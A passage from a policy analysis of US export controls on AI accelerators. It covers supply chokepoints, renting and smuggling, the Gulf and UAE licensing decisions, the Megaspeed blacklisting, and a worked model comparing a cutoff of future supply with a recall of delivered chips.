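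The rules also cover chips that no American company designed. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can need an American licence if its makers used certain American software or technology, or if the factory contains certain American equipment, as nearly every advanced factory does. Suppose a Korean start-up designs an accelerator, has it made in Taiwan and wants to sell it to a Gulf state. Washington could forbid the sale, because the designers probably used American software to lay out the circuits and the factory uses American machines to deposit and etch the layers. Washington used the rule against Huawei in 2020, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped shipping to the company that September.

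TSMC makes almost all the leading accelerators outside China, so its compliance does much to limit a cut-off partner's supply, but some chips can still get through. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the 910C, which Huawei sold years after losing access to TSMC, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

High-bandwidth memory is another chokepoint. Its makers stack memory chips and place the stacks next to the processor, so that data can travel through thousands of very short wires. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the latest types in large quantities. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascends it expects that year, only about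 240,000 will have high-bandwidth memory made in China, and half will use a slower type of memory.

Lithography limits the processors China can make. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which can print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, uses older machines and prints some layers in several passes, which takes longer and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own extreme ultraviolet machines in production before 2030.

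Allied governments therefore share control over the supply of chips. Feith says cooperation with the Netherlands since 2019 has kept China from the frontier of chipmaking, but complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China large amounts of equipment, parts and servicing. Allies might cooperate even less if Washington cut off a Gulf state over a dispute they considered unimportant. Still, none of them could easily take over as the supplier, because none now makes large numbers of advanced accelerators without American technology. In 1976, by contrast, the United States had to persuade France to hold back a reprocessing plant that France could build on its own.

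### Renting, buying used chips and smuggling

Renting avoids most of these obstacles, because the chips can stay in a country that is still allowed to buy them. Chinese companies have rented American chips as far away as Ashburn, Virginia, according to Feith. Rented chips are as good as those the customer used before the cutoff, and the customer can start as soon as a data centre has room. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres limits renting by companies headquartered in China, but a Gulf company could still rent unless Washington widened the rule.

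The main drawbacks of renting are the price and the loss of control. Renting 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $260 million a year. Buying the same number of B300s at Epoch AI's figure of $40,000 each would cost $400 million, not counting servers, buildings and electricity. A partner that rented for two years would therefore spend more than the chips' purchase price without owning any of them. Its data would also be stored in another country, which defeats the purpose of a national AI project.

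A partner can lose rented computing capacity as quickly as it gained it. In November 2026, Chinese AI companies were rushing to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they feared new American limits on remote use (The Star, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). By early December, after the US introduced the limits, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving money from Nvidia to domestic chips (Reuters, *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs*, 2026).

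American re-export rules apply to used chips as well as new ones. Used chips are also scarce, because owners can earn so much by keeping them. A partner could buy from sellers who ignore the rules, but the second-hand market would then be hard to distinguish from smuggling.

China has shown that smuggling can work on a large scale. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power and three-quarters of what Huawei will make in 2026. Feith also describes a March 2026 American indictment alleging a $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia servers to China through Malaysia. A smaller country would lack China's network of brokers, but it would also need far fewer chips. Thousands of H100s in ordinary servers would be a realistic target. A heavy, liquid-cooled GB300 rack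 is harder to hide and to install without help. Smuggling also depends on someone else still being able to buy chips, so the chip tracking described earlier would make it harder for a cut-off partner as well as for China.

### Making chips at home

A partner could design its own accelerator in two or three years if it hired experienced engineers. It would then need a factory to make the chip, and the US foreign direct product rule would apply to nearly all suitable factories. A domestic design therefore does little to protect a partner from a US cutoff, although it reduces what the partner pays Nvidia.

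Building a factory for advanced chips costs more than $20 billion, and the machines come from the same few American, Dutch and Japanese companies. India's first large commercial chip factory, a joint project of Tata and Taiwan's Powerchip, will make chips with features of 28 nanometres or more, a technology that was new in 2011. China has a huge home market, has trained thousands of specialists and has spent far more than any likely partner could, but it still cannot make enough accelerators. The nuclear comparison is misleading here, because several countries learned to enrich uranium within a couple of decades, and a centrifuge plant built years ago still makes fuel that any reactor can use. Chip technology keeps advancing, so a factory that took ten years to reach today's level would be ten years out of date when it opened.

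### Does withholding chips speed up the alternatives?

Nvidia argues that export controls create its competitors. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that it had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). By the time Washington first approved sales of the H200 to China, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. Licensed H200 sales brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, Huxiu reports, and Nvidia warned investors that its absence from China was helping rivals gain customers and developers. The Swiss bank UBS expects Chinese makers to have 88 per cent of their home market by 2028 (*Chinese AI chips to capture 88% of home market by 2028*, The Star, 2026).

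The effect on software may last longest. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek published tools that let programmers use one set of commands for both Nvidia and Ascend chips. Each company that adapts its programs makes the next one's switch easier. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. But developers who can't get Western chips have a strong reason to fix that software.

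Supporters of controls reply that China would have built its own industry anyway. Feith points out that it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions, and that its drive for self-reliance began well before the chip controls. On this view, selling chips to China would give its AI companies more computing power without slowing Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. It also calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's. This is close to Epoch AI's figure for chips with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, for which Nvidia's lead in 2026 is nearly 200-fold, though it looks inconsistent with Epoch AI's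 4 per cent figure.

Both sides have good evidence, but for different parts of the problem. Controls seem to have moved customers and programmers towards Chinese chips, but they have not quickly increased production of those chips, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. For the same reason, cutting off a Gulf state would add another customer to the queue but would not raise Chinese production much in the short run.

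The shortage will not last indefinitely. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, could process 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and analysts expect that to reach 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI still expects Huawei to make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million, far fewer than Nvidia would be making by then but more than half of what Nvidia makes now. A partner that wanted to keep its share of world computing power could not rely on Huawei this decade. By about 2030, though, Huawei might be able to supply a partner that only needed enough chips to run its public services.

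Four figures would help to settle how long alternatives stay scarce. The thresholds for exports and prices are rough judgements.

| What to watch | Late 2026 | Alternatives still scarce | Substitution well under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | Under 4% | About 1% in 2028 | 10% or more in 2028 |
| CXMT's monthly wafers for high-bandwidth memory | 30,000 forecast for year-end | 100,000 or fewer at the end of 2028 | Well over 100,000 at the end of 2028 |
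| Ascends delivered outside China in a year | No published count | Tens of thousands | Several hundred thousand |
| Price of an Ascend 950DT | Over 250,000 yuan and rising | Stays high | Falls as output grows |

For a partner outside China, the number of chips that Chinese makers export matters most. Countries other than the United States and China had about 2.7 million H100-equivalents in early 2026 and, at recent growth rates, would add more than 4 million in a year. If Huawei exported its entire 2026 output, it would cover about a fifth of that increase. Chinese makers could take 88 per cent of the Chinese market, as UBS forecasts, and still have no chips left to export.

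## Has Washington been willing to withhold chips?

A partner cut off from American chips in late 2026 would struggle to replace them, so it matters whether Washington would do it. In 2025 and 2026 the US government often held chips back before delivery, whether for security reasons, to obtain investment, or because its own departments disagreed. But there is no known public case of it cutting off a partner country for breaking the conditions of an earlier sale. It came closest in November 2026, when it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspected of helping Chinese customers get Nvidia chips.

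| Date | Step | Effect on supply | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing framework | None, because nobody enforced it | Keep the most advanced computing among allies |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for H20 sales to China | Withheld until the summer | Slow Chinese AI |
| May 2025 | End of the framework, Gulf deals | Release promised | Exports and investment |
| May to November 2025 | Gulf licences pending | Delayed | Security checks and investment pledges |
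| November 2025 | Approvals for G42 and Humain | Released in part | Reward for those pledges, with security conditions |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China | Released with conditions | Revenue and market share |
| July 2026 | Upgrade of the United Arab Emirates | Released to listed buyers | Reward for a military partner and investor |
| November 2026 | Rule on overseas data centres | New licences required | Stop diversion and Chinese remote use |
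| November 2026 | Blacklisting of Megaspeed | Cut off | Risk of diversion |

### A framework nobody enforced

In its last full week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required an American licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. The framework dates from January 13, 2025, and companies had until May 15 to comply, according to *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a guide to a later rule by the law firm Covington. Close allies were largely exempt. Most other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, would have had a default quota equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, although vetted companies could have obtained more.

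The framework also controlled exports of model weights, the files that chips produce when they are used to train a model. The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it covered certain weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. This was the closest American chip law came to the nuclear claim over plutonium, but it restricted where the weights could go without giving the United States a right to demand them.

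On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told his enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the bureau formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights. The framework therefore withheld nothing, but partners learned that Washington could abandon a worldwide policy within four months of issuing it.

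### Slow licences for the Gulf

President Trump visited the Gulf that week, and American companies announced large deals with Saudi, Emirati and Qatari partners. The chips were slow to follow because older rules still required a licence for each sale to Saudi Arabia or the UAE. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years. In November 2025, six months after the visit, each received permission for up to 35,000. That was about a third of what G42 wanted for one year and a sixth of Humain's yearly average.

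Each company's approval still exceeded the abandoned framework's default quota for a whole country through 2027. A GB300 does more than twice as much arithmetic as an H100, so each approval was equivalent to over 70,000 H100s.

Several things caused the delay. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, and it attached security and reporting requirements. The State Department hinted at concerns about transferring sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's relationship with China. Some of this was bargaining and some was infighting, and officials in Abu Dhabi would have had trouble telling the two apart. Even after the approval, only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by July 2026, 14 months after the original announcements. If the world's stock of AI chips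 doubles every nine months, an order that arrives 14 months late gives its buyer about a third of the share of that stock it would have provided on time.

American pressure before chips are delivered has changed how partners behave. G42's chief executive said in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not otherwise keep working with American suppliers. In July 2025, within two weeks of press reports that Washington was drafting chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips. Both partners were still waiting for chips, and both gave up relatively little.

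The demand for investment makes the Gulf record harder to interpret. If the same official delays a licence over both Chinese access and unpaid investment pledges, the partner may conclude that it can resolve the concern about Chinese access by paying more towards its pledges.

### Restrictions on China that came and went

The US government showed most clearly in April 2025 that it could stop a trade it had been allowing, when it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell H20 chips to China. The government could do this without anyone having broken a condition. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for chips and components it could not easily sell to anyone else.

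The government reversed itself in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 in return for 25 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January 2026 by replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, but few sales followed.

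A partner could conclude from this that Washington will stop supply suddenly, even if that costs America's most valuable company billions, and that it will resume supply within months if the other side has something it needs. China had rare earths. Most chip buyers have nothing as hard to replace, though the Gulf states have a great deal of money.

Officials also kept changing their minds about a general rule. In early March 2026, Reuters reported a draft that might require countries wanting 200,000 chips or more to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department withdrew a draft from interagency review later that month. On July 14, Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). By August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls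 reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that a cut-down version might come out as early as September. The version that appeared in November was narrower than a worldwide framework and had no investment test.

### What the July rule released

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the most favoured category, alongside long-standing American allies (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The rule took effect on July 10, four days before its publication, and made it easier to send the UAE a wide range of military, space and industrial goods.

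For AI chips the bureau did something more complicated. It kept the licence requirement for the UAE as a whole but exempted a list of buyers:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

G42 no longer needs permission for each chip purchase and can buy an unlimited number. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days. Just Security describes the change as lifting restrictions on the UAE's ability to buy AI chips, which is about right for G42 but too broad for the country as a whole.

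The exemption also removed Washington's means of imposing conditions. Washington had attached the security and reporting requirements of November 2025 to export licences, so a buyer that needs no licence for new chips does not have to meet them for those chips. The requirements presumably still apply to chips that G42 received under the earlier licences, so one data centre could hold identical racks with different obligations. G42 must also still follow the general rules, including General Prohibition Ten and the requirement for a licence to supply chips to a company with a Chinese parent. But these rules do not require G42 to report regularly to Washington, so Washington will find it harder to detect a breach.

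The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts only until April 6, 2027. After that they must apply again unless they have "become U.S. companies", a phrase the bureau did not define, as Morgan Lewis notes. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

G42's free access lapses at this deadline unless somebody acts, so the deadline gives Washington more leverage than it might seem to. An official who wants to end the access does not have to accuse an ally of anything or persuade the President to punish it. The threat to South Korea's reactor loan in 1975 was credible for much the same reason.

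Washington could also restore the licence requirement before the deadline by removing G42 from the list. Export control law exempts these rules from the usual public notice and waiting period, so the change could take effect within days. It would apply to later shipments, and the chips G42 had already installed would stay in place.

### The November rule on overseas data centres

Four months after the UAE's upgrade, the government tightened controls on other partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for leading AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries it describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the group after consulting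 the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

The new requirement lets Washington delay sales without banning them, a power it had already used in the Gulf, and applies mostly to local companies. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) points out that the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand. If a Thai government displeased Washington, Thai companies might have to wait for chips while Microsoft and Amazon continued to build.

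The other main part of the rule, the limit on remote use by Chinese companies described earlier, restores some of what Washington gave up in July. The bureau placed it among the end-user restrictions it had kept in force for exempt UAE buyers, so it should also apply to G42. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to changes after delivery too, so a data centre that starts serving such customers above the threshold can need a licence even if it was not a party to the original export.

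Data centres already above the threshold that continue without a licence after 90 days face "future export restrictions". The government is trying to control how installed chips are used by threatening to withhold later deliveries. It was similarly cautious about installed chips in May 2026, when it reminded exporters that sales to companies with Chinese parents need a licence wherever the company is. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the rules to stop using or servicing their chips.

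Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, new licence requirements, or a lower status in the export-control system. Washington has not yet imposed these penalties on any country, but they are closer to a country-wide cutoff for bad behaviour than anything in the earlier rules. Malaysia was already responding before the rule appeared, saying on November 12 that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Korean news site inews24 (2026).

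It is less clear whether the administration as a whole supports such threats. In its announcement, the bureau attributed the decision and the drafting to the National Security Council and the Treasury. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations comments that it is unusual for the bureau to issue a rule that others wrote (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). If the bureau is distancing itself from a rule it would have to enforce, partners may doubt how strictly it will enforce it.

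### Megaspeed: a cutoff on suspicion

Megaspeed rents out computing power and was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. Since 2023 it has reportedly bought more than 136,000 accelerators in systems worth up to $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. That is almost four times as many chips as Washington approved for G42 in November 2025. US officials suspect the company of helping Chinese customers get around export controls, partly by selling them remote access. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

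On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its Entity List, the main American trade blacklist. They now need a licence to receive any item covered by US export rules, and the department will refuse applications by default. Those items can include spare parts and software updates, so the listing cuts off new supplies and at least some service.

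The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List without a proven breach. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, and notes that the government did not state that any diversion had occurred. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation. Blacklisting requires less proof than a conviction, so the government can act sooner.

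Even so, the listing took a long time. Officials began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, 18 months before the listing. Nvidia barred Megaspeed from new purchases sometime after that request, so the listing may have stopped few sales that Nvidia would otherwise have made. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the listing was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025. The pause in additions began around the time Washington and Beijing agreed to a trade truce, which may have made officials reluctant to blacklist anyone over Chinese access to chips.

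Politics probably affected when the pause ended. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned earlier that month after admitting a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia reinstated him on the day of the listing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company was in the news and Congress was preparing to question Huang, so doing nothing would have embarrassed the administration.

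The Megaspeed case shows that Washington will cut off a very large private customer without waiting for a conviction. It is weaker evidence that Washington would cut off a state, because Megaspeed had no air base or sovereign fund, and cutting it off did not require a quarrel with the government of Singapore. The listing does not require the company to give up the chips it already has.

### What a cutoff would cost the United States

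Cutting off the UAE would be far more expensive, though in 2026 lost sales may not be the largest cost. If the UAE bought the reported 500,000 chips a year at $40,000 each, Nvidia would receive about $20 billion a year. But customers are waiting for every chip Nvidia can make, so it could sell most of them elsewhere. The H20 was different because its only large market was China. If supply caught up with demand, a cutoff would cost Nvidia much more, and the company would have more reason to lobby against it.

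American companies also plan to own about four-fifths of those 500,000 chips, so cutting off the whole country would stop their projects too. Washington could exempt them, as it did in the five countries covered by the November rule, but Emirati ministries could then rent computing from the exempt companies, and the cutoff would affect them less. The UAE could also retaliate against American data centres already in the country.

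Investment gives the UAE a threat of its own. The July rule values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also welcomes a renewed promise by the UAE to match its investment in AI infrastructure at home with investment in American data centres. The UAE can withhold the next instalment of promised money, much as Washington can withhold approved chips that have not yet shipped.

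Just Security points to a half-billion-dollar stake that the UAE's national security adviser, who also chairs G42, bought in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. There is no public proof that this affected any licence, but it gives other partners reason to wonder whether Washington would apply the same rules to the UAE as to them.

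Military ties may matter most. The UAE hosts American forces and has been a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, a status it then shared only with India. The bureau justified the July upgrade partly by citing Emirati support during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. A President who needed Emirati airspace would be unlikely to end chip sales over a Chinese customer in an Abu Dhabi data centre, particularly if the evidence was disputed. President Carter faced a milder form of this problem in 1980, when he sent India more fuel for Tarapur partly to keep existing controls.

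American elections make threats of a long cutoff less believable. A partner that fell out with Washington in December 2026 could hope for a friendlier President in January 2029. By then, its share of the world's computing power would have fallen to about a seventh of its original size if the world's stock kept doubling every nine months. But the partner might expect relief much sooner, because the H20 restriction lasted only until the summer. Generous terms are equally uncertain. Just Security suggests that the UAE's upgrade may be vulnerable if relationships in the region shift or leadership in Washington changes.

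### Do wide sales build leverage or spend it?

The Trump administration argues that selling chips widely makes other countries depend on the United States. Lutnick defended sales of the H20 in July 2025 by saying that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. That month Trump also ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI hardware, models and software.

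The reasoning is that a country which installs Nvidia's chips will train its engineers on Nvidia's software and design its data centres around Nvidia's racks. Each new purchase makes it harder to switch to Huawei, so the country would lose more from a cutoff in five years than it would today. On this view, if a supplier keeps refusing licences, its customers never become dependent on it and learn to manage without it.

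China's experience supports part of this, since its leading developers still prefer to train on Nvidia's chips. Because of that dependence, American restrictions hurt Chinese companies, but they did not make the Chinese government comply. A smaller country with no chip industry and no rare earths might well behave differently.

Critics reply that the administration had leverage and gave it up. Just Security's analysis finds that the UAE offered no new security commitments in July and made no visible concessions over its ties with China or Russia, while the US government lost visibility and legal authority over what happens in Emirati data centres. The analysis predicts that Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states will ask for similar terms. Morgan Lewis also expects the UAE rule to become a template. If it does, Washington will find it difficult to refuse other partners the same terms.

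The critics are persuasive on oversight, but the UAE's promise about G42's ownership could be a real concession, because Washington has more control over American operators. That depends on what "become U.S. companies" means. A new majority of American directors with power over the data centres would matter a great deal, but a Delaware holding company with the same managers in Abu Dhabi would change very little. The November rule also restored some control over Chinese customers, which the critics could not have known in July.

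War has weakened the bargaining position of both sides. Iranian drones and missiles have hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline that summer, when Just Security published its analysis. According to that analysis, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States, assuming a six-month delay in construction, a 10 per cent rise in building costs and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of capital spending a year. A pause in deliveries is also less of a threat to a partner that cannot safely use more chips.

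The two sides also disagree about when leverage is worth having. A supplier that approves chips in small batches can ask for something each time, but it is an unreliable seller, and customers will look for alternatives as soon as Huawei or anyone else has chips to spare. Approving exports more freely may build a larger dependence, but the supplier can exploit it only if it is later prepared to cut off a country full of American investments. Washington tried the first approach with the UAE for 14 months and then switched to the second, with an expiry date for G42.

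G42's deadline of April 6, 2027 will be an early test of whether Washington will withhold chips. If the bureau extends the exemption even though the company's ownership and management have changed little, other partners will reasonably treat American deadlines as negotiable. If it lets the exemption lapse, G42 will again have to apply for permission to receive more chips.

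## Is ending future supply a stronger lever than recall?

For most of the life of a chip deal, a threat to end future supply should deter a partner far more than a threat to take chips back, because it is much more credible. But the threat to end supply weakens with every delivery, and if both sides know which delivery is the last, it no longer deters the partner once that delivery arrives.

In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) call the threat to cut off future licences Washington's "strongest tool" for making partners comply, reasoning that owners must replace AI chips every three to five years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, similarly assumes that chip sales have a fairly short-lived effect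 on a country's AI capacity.

Many A100s have already outlasted that estimate, so the need for replacements is a weak basis for the threat. The need for growth is a better one, because the world's stock of computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year. To keep pace, a buyer would have to add 150 units of computing power each year for every 100 it already had. Replacing chips that last eight years would take only 12 or 13 a year.

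### When does a threat deter a breach?

A partner thinking of breaking its conditions can compare what it would gain with what it should expect to lose. Call the gain *G*. The expected loss is *p* times *L*, where *p* is the partner's estimate of the chance that the supplier will act. *L* is what the partner would then lose compared with its outside option, the best supply it could get elsewhere, with later losses counting for less than earlier ones. The threat deters the breach if

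*pL* > *G*.

*p* is the probability that the supplier both discovers the breach and decides to act on it. A partner that puts the chance of each at 70 per cent should estimate *p* at about 0.5.

In a hypothetical example, a supplier has promised five yearly deliveries, each worth 100 to the partner. After a cutoff, the partner could replace each delivery with a substitute worth 20, so it would lose 80 per delivery. Value is multiplied by 0.9 for each year the partner has to wait for it. The partner puts the chance of a cutoff at 0.5.

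After the first delivery, four remain. Losing them would cost 80 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656), or about 248, so the expected loss is about 124. After the fourth, only one remains. Losing it would cost 72, so the expected loss is 36. The threat is therefore enough to deter a buyer from seeking a gain of 50 early in the deal, but not late in it.

If chips lose about 30 per cent of their value a year, the partner's installed chips are worth 250 by then. A successful recall would cost it more than three times as much as a cutoff. But if the partner thinks a recall has only a 0.05 chance of succeeding, given how easily it could refuse, its expected loss from a recall is 12.5.

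| Deliveries received | Loss from a cutoff | Expected loss (*p* = 0.5) | Value of installed chips | Expected loss from recall (*p* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 248 | 124 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 195 | 98 | 170 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 137 | 68 | 220 | 11 |
| 4 | 72 | 36 | 250 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 280 | 14 |

Recall is the stronger lever only in the last row, where no future supply is left to cut off. Even there, it would deter a partner who stood to gain 50 only if the partner thought recall had at least an 18 per cent chance of succeeding.

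A supplier could try to strengthen a recall by threatening to end supply if the partner kept the chips, but this works only while the partner has few chips to return. After one delivery the threat should work, because the partner would lose more from an even chance of a cutoff (124) than from returning the chips (100). After three deliveries it fails even if the cutoff is certain, because the chips are worth 220 to the partner and future supply is worth only 137.

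Compensation would further weaken the threat of recall. If the supplier paid market value for returned chips, as the US-India nuclear agreement provides for nuclear items, the partner would lose only the difference between that payment and what the chips were worth to it. That difference could still be large in a shortage.

The cutoff figures assume that the supplier acts before the next delivery. If a breach followed the first delivery and took two years to discover and prove, two more shipments would have arrived, and the expected loss would be about 55 instead of 124. Such a delay is realistic, since Washington blacklisted Megaspeed 18 months after asking for Nvidia's sales records. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records on a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore, as lawmakers examine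 whether officials mishandled it.

The value of the substitute matters just as much. If Chinese chips improved until the substitute was worth 60 instead of 20, every cutoff loss in the table would halve.

### The obsolescing bargain

Mining and oil companies faced a similar loss of leverage decades ago, which the economist Raymond Vernon called the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that a foreign company has the advantage before investing because it has skills the host country lacks and could build elsewhere, so the host offers it generous terms. Once the company has put its money into a mine it can't move, bargaining power passes to the host, which can raise taxes or take the mine.

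Governments often used this power. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites a count of at least 1,535 firms that had to give up their businesses in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. Some firms protected themselves better than others. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott got nearly full compensation, which Eden and colleagues credit to the alliances it had built in Chile and abroad. Anaconda, which had no such allies in Chile, got nothing at the time.

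Chips fit Vernon's account in that the supplier has most control before delivery and the partner has most afterwards. The fit is closest for an American cloud company that builds a data centre in the Gulf. The company pays for the chips and the building upfront and earns the money back over several years, during which the host could change the terms.

An ordinary chip sale is different because the seller is paid at about the time of delivery. Nvidia has no investment left to protect in chips it has sold to G42, so the UAE can't pressure Nvidia by taxing them. The United States still has a stake in whether G42 follows US conditions on how the chips are used.

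Chips also differ from mines because their technology changes fast. A copper mine can produce for decades without new help from the company that dug it, but a partner that wants to keep up in AI needs each new generation of chips. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no general shift of power to the host country like the one in mining and oil. In industries with changing technology and globally integrated production, the foreign company lost bargaining power very slowly and could even gain it. Kobrin measured bargaining success by the share of each subsidiary that its parent company owned, which is a rough measure. Still, the result fits Vernon's own view that companies regain their advantage when an industry's technology becomes more demanding.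 Oil companies, for example, recovered some power when production moved into deep water.

In Thomas and Worrall's model, a known end date prevents any investment. The host would seize the investment in the final period because it would have no future investment to lose. The company foresees this and won't invest in that period, which makes the previous period the final one, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. A chip seller would still trade, since it gets paid on delivery, but it should expect little restraint from the buyer after the last shipment.

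An open-ended relationship avoids this. Suppose the deal has no fixed end, and after each delivery the partner sees an 80 per cent chance that the supplier will offer another the next year if the partner behaves. Each future year is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times the one before, and a cutoff costs the partner 80 × 0.72 ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 206. The expected loss is about 103, however many deliveries the partner has already received. The threat continues to deter a gain of 50 as long as the partner puts the chance of another delivery above about 62 per cent.

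New chip generations create this kind of relationship even if no contract requires it. A partner that has received all 35,000 of its GB300s will soon want the chips that replace them. If chips stopped improving quickly or the partner decided it had enough, the effect would fade and the bargain would obsolesce much as Vernon described.

### Which response fits which breach?

A threat works only if the loss falls on whoever would gain from the breach. Cutting off a country's supply often fails this test, because private companies or outsiders commit many breaches.

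| Breach | Likely culprit | Most suitable response | Value of a national cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling of chips | Traders and front companies | Prosecution, blacklisting and tracking | Useful if the government tolerates smuggling |
| Remote use by a barred customer | Data-centre operator | Close the account and withhold the operator's next chips | Small, unless the state protects the operator |
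| Theft of a model's weights | Hackers, insiders or a foreign intelligence service | Stop placing valuable models at the site until it is secure | Small, because the thief keeps the file |
| Seizure of a site | Host government | End all supply and freeze assets | High early in a deal |
| One decisive use | Government or its armed forces | Limit access in advance | Punishes too late |

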